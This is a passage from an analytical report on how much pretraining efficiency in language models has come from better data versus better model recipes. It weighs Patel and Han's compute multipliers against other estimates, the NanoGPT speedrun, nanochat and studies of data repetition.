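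The budgets were small, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and even the largest was half the smallest in the DCLM testbed. By the Chinchilla rule, 10¹⁷ FLOPs is enough to train a model of about 29 million parameters on 0.6 billion tokens, and 10¹⁹ is enough for about 290 million parameters and 5.8 billion tokens. Patel and Han searched for the model size with the lowest held-out loss for each combination and budget instead of relying on this rule.

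No corpus runs out at these budgets, since OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens are more than the largest run needs under the rule. The experiment therefore compares the quality of a typical sample from each corpus, and Ultra-FineWeb's hundredfold larger size gives it no advantage.

Patel and Han also tuned the learning rate, which had been worth about three CORE points in the DCLM testbed.

Choosing the best model size for every combination makes the comparison fair, but it leaves one real discovery out of the measured gains from better recipes. Until 2022, developers followed a rule that made their models too large for the amount of training text. Chinchilla corrected this, and in the grid the GPT-2 recipe gets the benefit of that correction three years early. Steven Byrnes, reviewing the evidence on efficiency gains in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), thinks the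 mistake probably made little difference until training runs became very large. If he is right, excluding this gain hardly matters at 10¹⁹ FLOPs but would matter much more at the scale of a modern developer's training runs.

For the final comparison, Patel and Han scored each model on OLMES and repeated runs with several random seeds to reduce the noise.

### Reading a multiplier off the curves

Patel and Han measured the data's compute multiplier by comparing runs that shared a recipe, and the recipe's multiplier by comparing runs that shared a corpus.

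When matching a score required a compute budget outside the range they ran, Patel and Han extrapolated. With a multiplier of 12, for example, a model trained on the old corpus would need 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to match a 10¹⁹-FLOP run on the new corpus, far more than the largest run in the experiment. By contrast, a model trained on the new corpus would match the old one's 10¹⁹-FLOP score after about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, well inside the range. The extrapolated answer depends on the assumed shape of the curve beyond the budgets they ran.

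### Twelve times from data, under four times from recipes

At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, Patel and Han attribute a 12.0-fold reduction in compute over the six years to better data and a 3.7-fold reduction to better recipes. They also give a yearly rate for data and recipes improving together. The last column of the table, the third row and the six-year figure in the fourth row are calculated from their numbers.

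| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute multiplier | Multiplier per year | Doublings of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12.0 | 1.51 | 3.6 |
| Recipe only | 3.7 | 1.24 | 1.9 |
| Product of the two | 44 | 1.88 | 5.5 |
| Data and recipe together | 15 | 1.57 | 3.9 |

Patel and Han's headline is that data contributed 3.24 times more than recipes (12.0 divided by 3.7). That ratio correctly compares training bills, since a run with only better data would cost 3.24 times less than one with only better recipes. But it is a poor measure of how much progress each side made, because multipliers compound. If both sides kept their yearly rates for another six years, the multipliers would grow to 144 for data and about 14 for recipes, and the ratio would rise from 3.24 to 10.5, although neither side had sped up or slowed down.

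Logarithms avoid this problem:

ln 12.0 / ln 3.7 = 2.48 / 1.31 = 1.9

On this measure, data contributed about 1.9 times as much as recipes, or 65% of the total.

The improvement from data in this experiment, 51% a year, is close to the 43% to 47% a year implied by the DCLM testbed's scores from C4 to DCLM-Baseline. The agreement is encouraging because the two experiments used different corpora, benchmarks and budgets, but both rates depend heavily on which corpora begin and end each series.

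Byrnes had guessed at the same split seven months earlier. He started from nanochat, a small open project whose model matches GPT-2's CORE score at about a 600th of the cost. He guessed that the 600-fold reduction might come from multiplying a factor of 8 for better data, 5 for better learning algorithms, 6 for cheaper hardware and 2.5 for faster code. This also puts data ahead of algorithms, but by less, since the ratio of their logarithms is 1.3. He chose the four factors to fit the total and describes himself as far from expert, so his guess is weak support for the measured numbers.

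At a joint rate of 1.57× a year, the compute needed for a given score halves about every 18 months. Epoch AI estimates a halving about every 8 months, a figure Byrnes quotes and disputes. Part of the difference may come from improvements that matter more in larger runs, which this experiment would miss because it stops at 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

### Whether the two gains multiply

Patel and Han describe the gains from data and recipes as mostly independent, meaning that a better corpus helps about equally under an old recipe and a new one. They support this with a linear model that adds one number for the recipe to one for the corpus and explains 88% of the variance in OLMES scores.

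If the gains were fully independent, the multipliers should combine in a simple way. Let m be the points a new recipe adds, d the points a new corpus adds, and k the points gained per tenfold increase in compute. If every curve is a straight line with the same slope,

score = a + m + d + k log₁₀ C

where a is a constant. The recipe's multiplier is then 10^(m/k) and the corpus's is 10^(d/k). Changing both gives 10^((m+d)/k), which is exactly their product. By this reasoning the joint gain should be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. The joint rate of 1.57 gives 1.57⁶, or about 15. The separate yearly rates are the sixth roots of 12.0 and 3.7, so it seems right to convert the joint rate in the same way, and rounding can't account for a threefold gap.

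The 88% figure doesn't settle the matter, because a linear model can fit a grid well overall and still be far off where both the data and the model recipe are newest. Suppose that data and recipes both improve evenly over the years, and that the gain from each shrinks as the other advances, by just enough to reduce 44 to 15. An additive model fitted to all 49 combinations would still explain about 97% of the variance. Patel and Han's model leaves 12% unexplained, four times what this overlap would produce, so the unexplained variance could include the whole shortfall and a good deal of noise.

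The two kinds of improvement plausibly overlap. A better optimizer might reduce the training a model wastes on junk text, and filtering out that text would then help less.

The gap could also appear with no overlap if the curves bend. Small models often score near guessing, then improve faster as they grow. Suppose an old combination's score would rise 5 points with the next tenfold increase in compute and 10 points with the one after that. A recipe that adds 2.5 points is then worth 3.2 times the compute, and a corpus that adds 5 points is worth 10 times. With no overlap, they add 7.5 points together, which is worth 18 times the compute on this curve, although the product of the two multipliers is 32. If the curve bent the other way, the joint gain would be larger than the product.

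Noise could also explain the threefold gap in compute. On a log scale, threefold is about half of a tenfold increase, so if OLMES scores rise 5 points per tenfold increase, an error of 2.4 points in the newest combination's score would be enough to create the gap.

The explanation for the shortfall affects how to divide the fifteenfold gain between data and recipes. If the shortfall reflects a real overlap, and if the separate gains are measured from the 2019 recipe and the 2019 corpus, the division depends on which change is counted first, because only the remainder is credited to the second.

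| Order of the changes | Credit to data | Credit to recipes | Data's share in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data first, then new recipe | 12.0 | 1.25 | 92% |
| New recipe first, then new data | 4.0 | 3.7 | 52% |
| Average of the two orders | 7.0 | 2.1 | 72% |

Data contributes more to the gain than the model recipe in either order, but its lead ranges from almost nothing to more than ten to one. "Mostly data" is therefore a fair summary of the experiment, but any exact ratio depends on how one assigns the shared part. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 to estimate how far open pretraining advanced in six years gives about three times the measured fifteenfold gain.

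### The Pile, GPT-NeoX and the choice of corpora

The newer ingredient didn't always win. Models trained on The Pile scored below models trained on OpenWebText, which is older and far smaller.

OpenWebText did well because Reddit users had, in effect, chosen its pages by hand, and the training budgets were too small for its lack of size to matter. Raffel and colleagues had found in 2019 that a small corpus built from Reddit links matched or beat C4 on most of their tasks. Much of the Pile is code, scientific papers, patents and court opinions, which OLMES hardly tests, and the RefinedWeb team had also found that it did worse than plain web text on common-sense benchmarks. The Pile might have come out well ahead on a test of programming or legal knowledge.

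The GPT-NeoX recipe scored below the GPT-2 recipe at the largest budget. EleutherAI designed GPT-NeoX for a model of 20 billion parameters, about 70 times the size that the Chinchilla rule gives for 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Choices suited to training such a large model across many chips may not help the experiment's much smaller models, and some of them save time without saving FLOPs, which wouldn't show up in the results. Random variation between runs could also explain a small reversal.

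Neither reversal directly affects the headline six-year multipliers, which depend on the first and last members of each series, but they make the yearly rates less meaningful. A rate of 1.51 a year suggests steady progress, but the data series includes at least one step backward, so later gains must have been larger to make up for it, as the DCLM scores also suggest.

The result depends heavily on which corpora represent 2019 and 2025. C4 also came out in 2019 and would have been a reasonable starting point. The experiment used Ultra-FineWeb for 2025, but Nemotron-CC dates from the same year. An earlier edition of the open-sci-ref project, LAION's *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01*, trained models of 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters on eight corpora, including C4 and The Pile. According to OpenEuroLLM (2025), a European language-model project that cooperated on the work, the high-quality subset of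 Nemotron-CC was consistently the best, followed by DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu. Ultra-FineWeb wasn't among the eight, so it is unclear whether Nemotron-CC would have raised or lowered the 2025 endpoint.

### The authors' reservations

Patel and Han argue that model research still mattered, mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. As models, training runs and clusters of chips grow, gradients (the signals that tell each parameter how to change) can explode or vanish, memory can run out, and training can become too slow to finish. Much of the research went into solving these problems. A compute multiplier can't measure this gain, because if the 2019 recipe fails on a very large run, no amount of extra compute will let it catch up.

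Other recipe gains exist at small scale but grow with the compute budget. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 4 at 10²⁵. OLMo 2 doesn't use such a design, so the grid doesn't measure its value. Byrnes estimates a factor of two to three. Multiplying the 3.7 for recipes by that factor would give 7 to 11, close to data's 12. This calculation combines an estimate for large models with a measurement on small ones, so it can't replace the missing experiment, but it shows that one omitted design could erase most of data's lead.

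The data results may also change with scale. Patel and Han suspect that large models need less careful filtering than the small ones they trained. Evidence from the DCLM testbed is mixed, since FineWeb-Edu's lead over RefinedWeb disappeared in larger runs while DCLM-Baseline's lead grew.

They also did not study synthetic text, which developers use widely. They write that if rewritten or generated text can't extend the supply of good pages, the main source of pretraining progress will stall, because people can only curate a fixed body of text so far. They say they have no active reason to expect such a stall, and they mention researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could speed up data work by running many small tests.

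### The case for perplexity

No other team appears to have repeated the experiment. The most developed objection is that Patel and Han should have used perplexity, as a reader argued in the comments under the post. Two months later, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed perplexity on held-out text as a way to compare models from different developers. He reported a log-perplexity (the same quantity as loss) of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and under 0.8 for the company's recent models, and argued that new abilities had emerged as the number fell. He was not replying to Patel and Han, but if he is right, their reliance on ten easy benchmarks looks like a weakness.

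Patel and Han argue that loss on a fixed dataset can't fairly rank models trained on different data. OpenAI's own test set supports their argument because its held-out text comes from OpenAI's codebase, as Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post from the research organisation METR. On a test like that, a model trained on The Pile, which takes 8% of its text from GitHub, would probably beat one trained only on educational web pages, because The Pile contains more code. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, similarly points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that models with different tokenizers, training methods and datasets get different scores for reasons unrelated to ability.

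OpenAI's numbers also can't be used to separate the effect of data from that of recipes, because each new model changed the data, the recipe and probably the amount of compute. They do show that the pace of pretraining progress can change abruptly. According to Cotra and colleagues, OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Patel and Han's series ends in 2025, so the 1.57-fold yearly rate can't be assumed to hold after that.

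The critics' case for loss is stronger when comparing recipes, because all the models in a column of the grid trained on the same corpus. Within a column, loss would be a fair measure and much less noisy than OLMES. Patel and Han already used it to choose model sizes. Publishing a second set of recipe multipliers based on loss would show whether the 3.7 figure depends on the benchmark.

A measure between loss and accuracy might help in comparing the corpora. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) ranked 25 datasets by training 1-billion-parameter models on each and averaging their scores on the ten OLMES tasks over three seeds, then checked how well much smaller runs predicted the ranking. MMLU and the easier half of ARC were highly predictable with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute, and other tasks were less so. Two programming tests also became predictable when the team replaced accuracy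 with the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. Like loss, this probability changes smoothly, but it is measured on the same questions for every model, whatever text the model trained on.

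## Experiments on architecture and optimizers

Patel and Han's 3.7-fold saving from better recipes is measured against the GPT-2 recipe, in runs of at most 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Most other estimates of model-side progress are far larger. Some use older designs as the baseline, and some compare published models, whose developers changed the data, the recipe and the compute budget together.

### Estimates from published models

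The best-known estimate is from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the study behind Epoch AI's halving time of about 8 months. The team gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 for which it could find the publication date, the number of parameters, the amount of training text, and the loss on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older test corpus. It then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which parameters and text become more effective every year:

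L = A/(N·e^(a(Y − Y₀)))^α + B/(D·e^(b(Y − Y₀)))^β

Here Y is the publication date, Y₀ a reference year, and a and b the yearly growth rates. Compute is proportional to N times D, so compute efficiency grows at the rate a + b and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(a + b) years. The team's median estimate of this halving time is 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is roughly a threefold efficiency gain per year.

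Extending that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain, though others often quote the figure as covering 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive. No pair of models in their data shows a gain that large, and they warn that some improvements may help only at large scale.

The estimate also includes gains from better training text, not just from model research. A model that reached a lower loss because its developers cleaned their text better looks the same in this data as one with a better architecture. Ho and colleagues say their method can't separate the two effects.

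The economist's objection to this kind of estimate is selection bias. In Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, the argument starts from the fact that laboratories choose how much to train after seeing how good their methods are. If we keep only the data term of the formula and take logarithms, we get

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

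where ε is how far a laboratory's methods are ahead of the usual ones for that year. Ho and colleagues don't observe ε. If laboratories with better methods tend to use less text, loss seems to fall only slowly as text increases, and the fitted β is too small. The rate of progress is β_year/β, so a small β inflates it.

Whitfill points out that controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, while the fit by Ho and colleagues gives about 0.04. As a first pass, he concludes that they overstate the yearly rate about ninefold. Using the 0.28 in DeepMind's original formula would make the overstatement sevenfold. Ho and colleagues attribute their low exponent to the scale of the models they studied. Applied literally to the whole formula, a ninefold cut in the growth rate would shrink 22,000 to about 3, but Whitfill doesn't claim this.

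The estimate could also be too low, if the laboratories with the best methods also have the most text. In Whitfill's simulations, where true progress was 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between methods and text was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

A later estimate, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, uses benchmark scores in place of loss. The team combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability number C for each model. It then assumed that

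C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, it looked at three families of Llama models, since the models within a family share a recipe and data but differ in compute. This avoids part of Whitfill's problem. The average k was 0.168, and among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 a year.

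That estimate depends heavily on k. The first two Llama families give 5 and 4, the third gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. The models are finished products, so the sixfold rate also includes gains from better data, fine-tuning and the step-by-step reasoning that developers added from 2024.

### Changing one component at a time

Whitfill recommended experiments in which the researcher, not the laboratory, sets the compute or the algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments by training a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters on C4, swapping one component at a time for an older or rival version, and measuring how much compute each resulting model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That was the lowest loss all the models could reach, but it is still high, equivalent to giving the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 200.

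| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Activation function inside each layer: GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Word order: sinusoidal to rotary encoding | 1.44 |
| Learning-rate schedule: best of three against worst | under 1.05 |
| Normalization: after each layer to before it | 1.87 |
| Normalization: LayerNorm to the simpler RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Optimizer: plain gradient descent (SGD) to AdamW | 1.67 |

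SGD applies one step size to every parameter, while AdamW adjusts the step for each parameter according to the size of its recent gradients.

The combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains. The team built a "retro" Transformer with the older activation function, word-order encoding, normalization and schedule. The product of the separate gains is 3.55, but the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. Starting from an LSTM, the recurrent design that the Transformer replaced, the product is 21.7 and the measured gain 7.9. These figures come from curves fitted to runs of many sizes. Single training runs give gains of 2.7 and 5.9, still well short of the products.

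Gundlach and colleagues give the analogy of a Model T engine, which would probably work worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Swapping one old part into a new design therefore exaggerates how much that part has improved. The shortfall in both cases is a little under threefold, about the same as the gap between the product and the joint gain in Patel and Han's grid.

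### Gains that grow with compute

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward, while a Transformer can look back at every earlier token in its window. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best runs at each budget:

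L − 1.9 = A·C^(−α)

| Design | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the advantage of one over the other hardly changes with scale. The LSTM's exponent is smaller, which means that its loss falls more slowly as compute rises. Setting the two losses equal gives the factor by which an LSTM's budget must exceed a Transformer's budget C:

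f(C) = (A_LSTM/A_T)^(1/α_LSTM) · C^(α_T/α_LSTM − 1)

For the retro Transformer, the exponent on C is 0.33, so each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the multiplier f. With the rounded values in the table, f is about 29 at 10¹⁷ FLOPs, 130 at 10¹⁹ and 1,400 at 1.3 × 10²², which the team takes as a typical budget for notable models in 2023. Using unrounded values, the team calculates 1,309 for that budget.

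The team divides this factor of 1,309 into two parts, because developers sized the early Transformers by a rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended in 2020 and Chinchilla later corrected. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens of text, while the Chinchilla rule gives about 10 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens. By DeepMind's loss formula, switching to the Chinchilla rule has the same effect as using 3.7 times the compute, and the remaining factor of 352 comes from replacing the LSTM.

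The Chinchilla gain also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues' formula puts it at 1.0 at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, 1.2 at 10²⁰, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. Leaving this gain out of Patel and Han's grid therefore made no difference. The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule, but outsiders don't know whether that is true for many models.

Smaller component changes and mixture-of-experts designs add a factor of 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The LSTM replacement and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of this on a log scale. The estimate of 22,000 is still 6.5 times larger. The team lists better data selection among the possible reasons for the gap, along with tokenizers, errors in its exponents and many small innovations that it didn't test.

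The extrapolation is the weak point. The largest Transformer run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs by the 6ND estimate, so the figures for 2023 extend the fitted lines by a factor of about 65,000. The team recalculated the total with the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller. If the lines are held at their measured values at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. If A is held fixed instead, the total ranges from 17 to 2.16 million, but the lines no longer fit the measured runs.

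The exponents also vary between studies. DeepMind's Transformers had an exponent of 0.154, with different text and a different tokenizer, while the LSTM and Transformer exponents here differ by less than 0.03. Researchers have also spent far more time tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the fitted line. The growth of the gain with scale is better supported, because it appears within the tested range. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9 at a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 at a loss 2.5 above it.

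Ho and colleagues had estimated the Transformer's gain in their 2024 study at only 6.6 for a budget of 10²² FLOPs, about a fiftieth of Gundlach's figure. Their method fits a steady improvement over time, but compute budgets were also growing steadily. The method could therefore count much of the gain from running Transformers at larger scale as yearly progress from new methods.

### Why the rate depends on the starting point

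Suppose a developer never changes its Transformer and only increases its compute about fourfold each year, the historical rate. As the loss falls, an LSTM would need an ever-larger multiple of the Transformer's compute to match it. With the exponents above, that multiple grows by roughly 60% to 70% a year, even though the developer's methods have not improved on last year's Transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues make the same calculation for mixture-of-experts Transformers. The multiplier grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at 2 relative to an ordinary Transformer. Readers therefore need to know the reference model and the compute budget to interpret a yearly rate of progress.

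The open corpora begin in 2019, after developers had replaced the LSTM, so a comparison with data should leave out that factor of 352. The remaining model-side gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs is 3.7 (the Chinchilla correction) × 2.6, or about 10. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs the Chinchilla correction gives no gain, which leaves 2.6, a little below Patel and Han's 3.7. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes also guesses that work on learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer, has produced a gain of less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He relies largely on an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, so his guess isn't independent support.

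### Mixture of experts and Muon

Mixture-of-experts designs are one of two improvements that could raise the total. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test them, because they are hard to train well at small scale, and instead took a twofold gain from the literature, which they regard as roughly an upper limit. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites two papers with much larger gains, sevenfold at 10²² FLOPs and twentyfold at 10²⁰. Both papers found that the gain grows with compute, yet the larger figure is for less compute, so they can't both be right about its size. If the gains multiplied, using 7 instead of 2 would raise the post-LSTM total at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs from about 10 to about 34.

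The other is Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and others developed in 2024, too late for the Gundlach study. AdamW treats each parameter separately. Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at once, and adjusts the proposed update so that it changes the matrix by about the same amount in every direction. A few strong directions then can't dominate the training step. Computing this exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates it with a short series of matrix multiplications called a Newton-Schulz iteration. In its simplest form, each pass replaces the update X with

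X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX

which pushes the strength of every direction toward 1.

In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that Muon needed about half the compute of AdamW to reach the same loss. This is the developer's own result, but others have adopted the method. METR (2026) lists Muon as the only breakthrough to come out of a public speed contest, and notes its use in Moonshot's Kimi K2 and in GLM-4.5, another large Chinese model. OLMo 2, the 2025 recipe in Patel and Han's grid, still uses AdamW, so the 3.7 doesn't include Muon. Simply doubling the 3.7 to include it would be a mistake, because the other gains combined to far less than the product of the individual gains.

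### The NanoGPT speedrun

The Muon optimizer came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, which Jordan started in 2024. Contestants train a small language model on eight H100 chips until its loss on held-out FineWeb text reaches 3.28, and the fastest training code holds the record. Because the corpus and the target are fixed, contestants can set records only by improving the model, the optimizer or the speed of the code, which makes the speedrun close to a natural experiment on model research.

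METR's note classifies the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes over that period, a 31-fold speedup.

| Origin of the idea | Share of the speedup (the three multiply) |
|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | 6.7 |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0 |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6 |

A 31-fold speedup in 22 months is 6.5-fold a year, but most of this was catching up. The contest started from a recipe that was years out of date, and all but one of the first 20 records applied or adapted published techniques. Later records included more inventions, but each saved less time.

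Many records also came from making the code faster without reducing the FLOPs. One only upgraded PyTorch, and another cut the time by 30% by switching to a new PyTorch tool for attention. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* separates the two kinds of change for one stretch of the contest. The six engineering changes in that period saved 9 seconds in total, 3 of them from a new version of an attention library. Byrnes argues that these gains are limited because a chip can't be more than 100% busy.

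The data isn't quite constant either. The same post lists a new way of aligning documents in the training stream as one of its machine-learning changes, and a later record used shorter sequences early in training. Both changed how FineWeb was fed to the model but not which pages the dataset contains.

According to METR, Whitfill and Hans Gundlach both compared the contest with the original GPT-2 training run of 2019 and found that the FLOPs needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year. They disagree about how much other software improvements contributed. Whitfill finds a 707-fold speedup on fixed hardware. Seven years of FLOP savings at 1.65 a year would give only about a 33-fold speedup, so faster execution would have to account for roughly another twentyfold. Gundlach's analysis, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, finds that FLOP savings track the training time well and that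 other software gains are minor.

A rate of 1.65 a year is much higher than the 1.24 that Patel and Han measured for recipes, and slightly higher than their 1.51 for data. Over six years it compounds to about 20-fold, against 3.7-fold for their recipes. Several differences may explain the gap. The contestants could tune everything to one small model, one corpus and one target loss, while OLMo 2 was designed for much larger models. The contestants also had Muon. Patel and Han scored their models on benchmarks, where a lower loss may not bring a proportional gain. METR warns that a trick for a 124-million-parameter model may not work at all for a model of 100 billion, so 1.65 is probably best read as an upper estimate for small models whose developers care only about loss.

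The contest still produces records, but the improvements have become small. According to a post by Wang (2026), the company Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds in June 2026, a reduction of about 3%. In a separate track that allows changes only to the optimizer, the company Prime Intellect reports that its AI agents used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips to reduce the number of training steps from 2,990 to 2,930, or 2%.

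### A dataset change on the nanochat leaderboard

Nanochat, the project whose 600-fold cost saving Byrnes tried to break down, has a leaderboard on which contestants may also change the data. They try to match the original GPT-2's CORE score of 25.65 in the least training time, again on eight H100 chips. Each entry lists what changed.

| Date | Main change | Hours | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 29 | Starting recipe | 3.04 | 25.85 |
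| February 2 | Deeper model, 8-bit arithmetic | 2.91 | 25.78 |
| February 5 | Larger batches | 2.76 | 26.02 |
| March 4 | Nvidia's ClimbMix as the training corpus | 2.02 | 25.71 |

Before March, nanochat trained on FineWeb-Edu. Replacing it cut the time by a factor of 1.37, while the two earlier model-side entries together had cut it by 1.10. These entries have slightly different CORE scores. If CORE rises by about 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, as it did in the DCLM testbed, adjusting for the differences gives factors of 1.27 for the data and 1.15 for the model. CORE is noisy, according to the contest's rules, and an error of half a point would change either figure by 12%. Held-out loss on the leaderboard also fell after the switch, but the losses aren't comparable if the held-out pages changed along with the corpus.

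The comparison is direct, but it is only between one corpus and one week of tuning. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Andrej Karpathy, who created nanochat, says that many of nanochat's improvements came from the NanoGPT speedrun, so it had already adopted many of the available ideas for improving the model before the leaderboard started.

A comparison with the DCLM testbed gives a rough idea of how much those earlier improvements helped. The testbed's 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 26.6 on CORE after training on FineWeb-Edu for 240 H100 hours. Nanochat's starting recipe scored 25.85 after 24 H100 hours on the same corpus. Allowing for the lower score, that is about an eightfold reduction in chip time from changes to the recipe and code alone. The two projects used different test software, and chip hours alone can't separate the effect of using fewer FLOPs from that of keeping the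 chips busier.

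## Tests at larger scale and over longer training

Almost all the data multipliers described so far come from runs of at most 5 × 10²² FLOPs that went through their corpus less than once. The largest developers use thousands of times more compute, and the multipliers could change at that scale. A larger model may respond differently to poor text, and a longer run can use up a filtered corpus long before training ends and then have to repeat it.

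### How quickly filtered text runs out

FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline contain little distinct text for a run as long as Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens, because their filters discard about 90% of pages and the rest include near-copies. The table below uses distinct-token estimates from Su and colleagues to calculate how many times such a run would repeat each corpus.

| Corpus | Published tokens | Distinct original tokens | Passes over the distinct text in 15 trillion tokens |
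|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 0.2 trillion | 75 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 15 |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 3.4 |

Developers also train on code, books and papers, so the real number of passes would be lower. But a larger model needs more text. A model with 1 trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule.

Small experiments don't reveal the shortage, because near-copies become more common as a corpus grows. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), Fang, Pouransari and colleagues found that near-copies made up 33% of a DCLM-Baseline built from the testbed's largest sample of Common Crawl, and 83% of one built from 20 times as many crawl files. They then sampled 138 billion tokens from the full corpus in several ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each sample.

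| How the text was drawn | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Documents at random | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| One copy of each document, then at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Whole groups of copies, so that duplicates are as common as in the full corpus | 34.1 | 25.1 |

A page with ten copies has ten chances of being in a random sample, and the gap between the first two rows suggests that widely copied pages are better than average. A small random sample therefore favors good pages but seldom includes the same one twice. The DCLM testbed's scores come from such samples, whereas training on the whole corpus would include all ten copies.

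The last row overstates the harm because only about a sixth of that sample was distinct text. That is roughly 3 tokens per parameter, while the full corpus would give the same model about 145. Fang and colleagues also found that setting the number of copies of each page by its quality score partly remedies the problem. In a test that selected pages from a duplicate-heavy sample of 280 billion tokens, allowing up to five copies of the best pages and fewer of the others raised CORE from 34.1 to 41.2.

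### How well small runs predict larger ones

Li and colleagues tested whether curation methods that do well in small experiments also do well in larger ones. They scored ten methods at each of four scales and correlated the results at the three smaller scales with those at the largest, 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The correlation was 0.838 for 412-million-parameter models, 0.956 at 1.4 billion parameters and 0.982 at 2.8 billion.

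They call this a rank correlation, but the figures are Pearson's r, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Squaring r gives the share of the variation at the large scale that the small-scale results predict, which is 70%, 91% and 96%. Runs with about a sixth of the large-scale compute therefore predicted the results there very well, and runs with less than a two-hundredth of it predicted them fairly well.

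The correlation between scales depends on which datasets are included. The plot of these correlations lists C4, Dolma, RedPajama, RefinedWeb and variants of DCLM's own method, but not FineWeb-Edu, which fell from first place at the smallest scale to third at the largest. Using the six tuned scores listed earlier for the smallest and largest scales, r is 0.91 without FineWeb-Edu and 0.64 with it.

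The compute multiplier can change with scale even when the correlation is perfect. If every gap between datasets doubled with scale, r would still be 1, but a threefold multiplier would become ninefold, because the multiplier is exponential in the gap. Li and colleagues trained one much larger model, with 6.9 billion parameters, on 2.6 trillion tokens, using about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOPs. That run made less than one pass over its corpus, and they trained no model of that size on a rival corpus.

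### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, 2023) trained more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, on subsets of C4. They compared runs on fresh text with runs that repeated a smaller amount of text to reach the same number of training tokens. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion tokens. The benchmark scores of a 4.2-billion-parameter model also held up for about four passes and then fell.

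They summarize the decline with a formula for D′, the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R the number of repeats (one less than the number of passes), and R\* a constant that they estimate at about 15. D′ can't exceed about 16U, however many times the text repeats.

| Passes | Worth in fresh passes |
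|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 7.8 |
| 15 | 10.1 |
| 75 | 15.9 |

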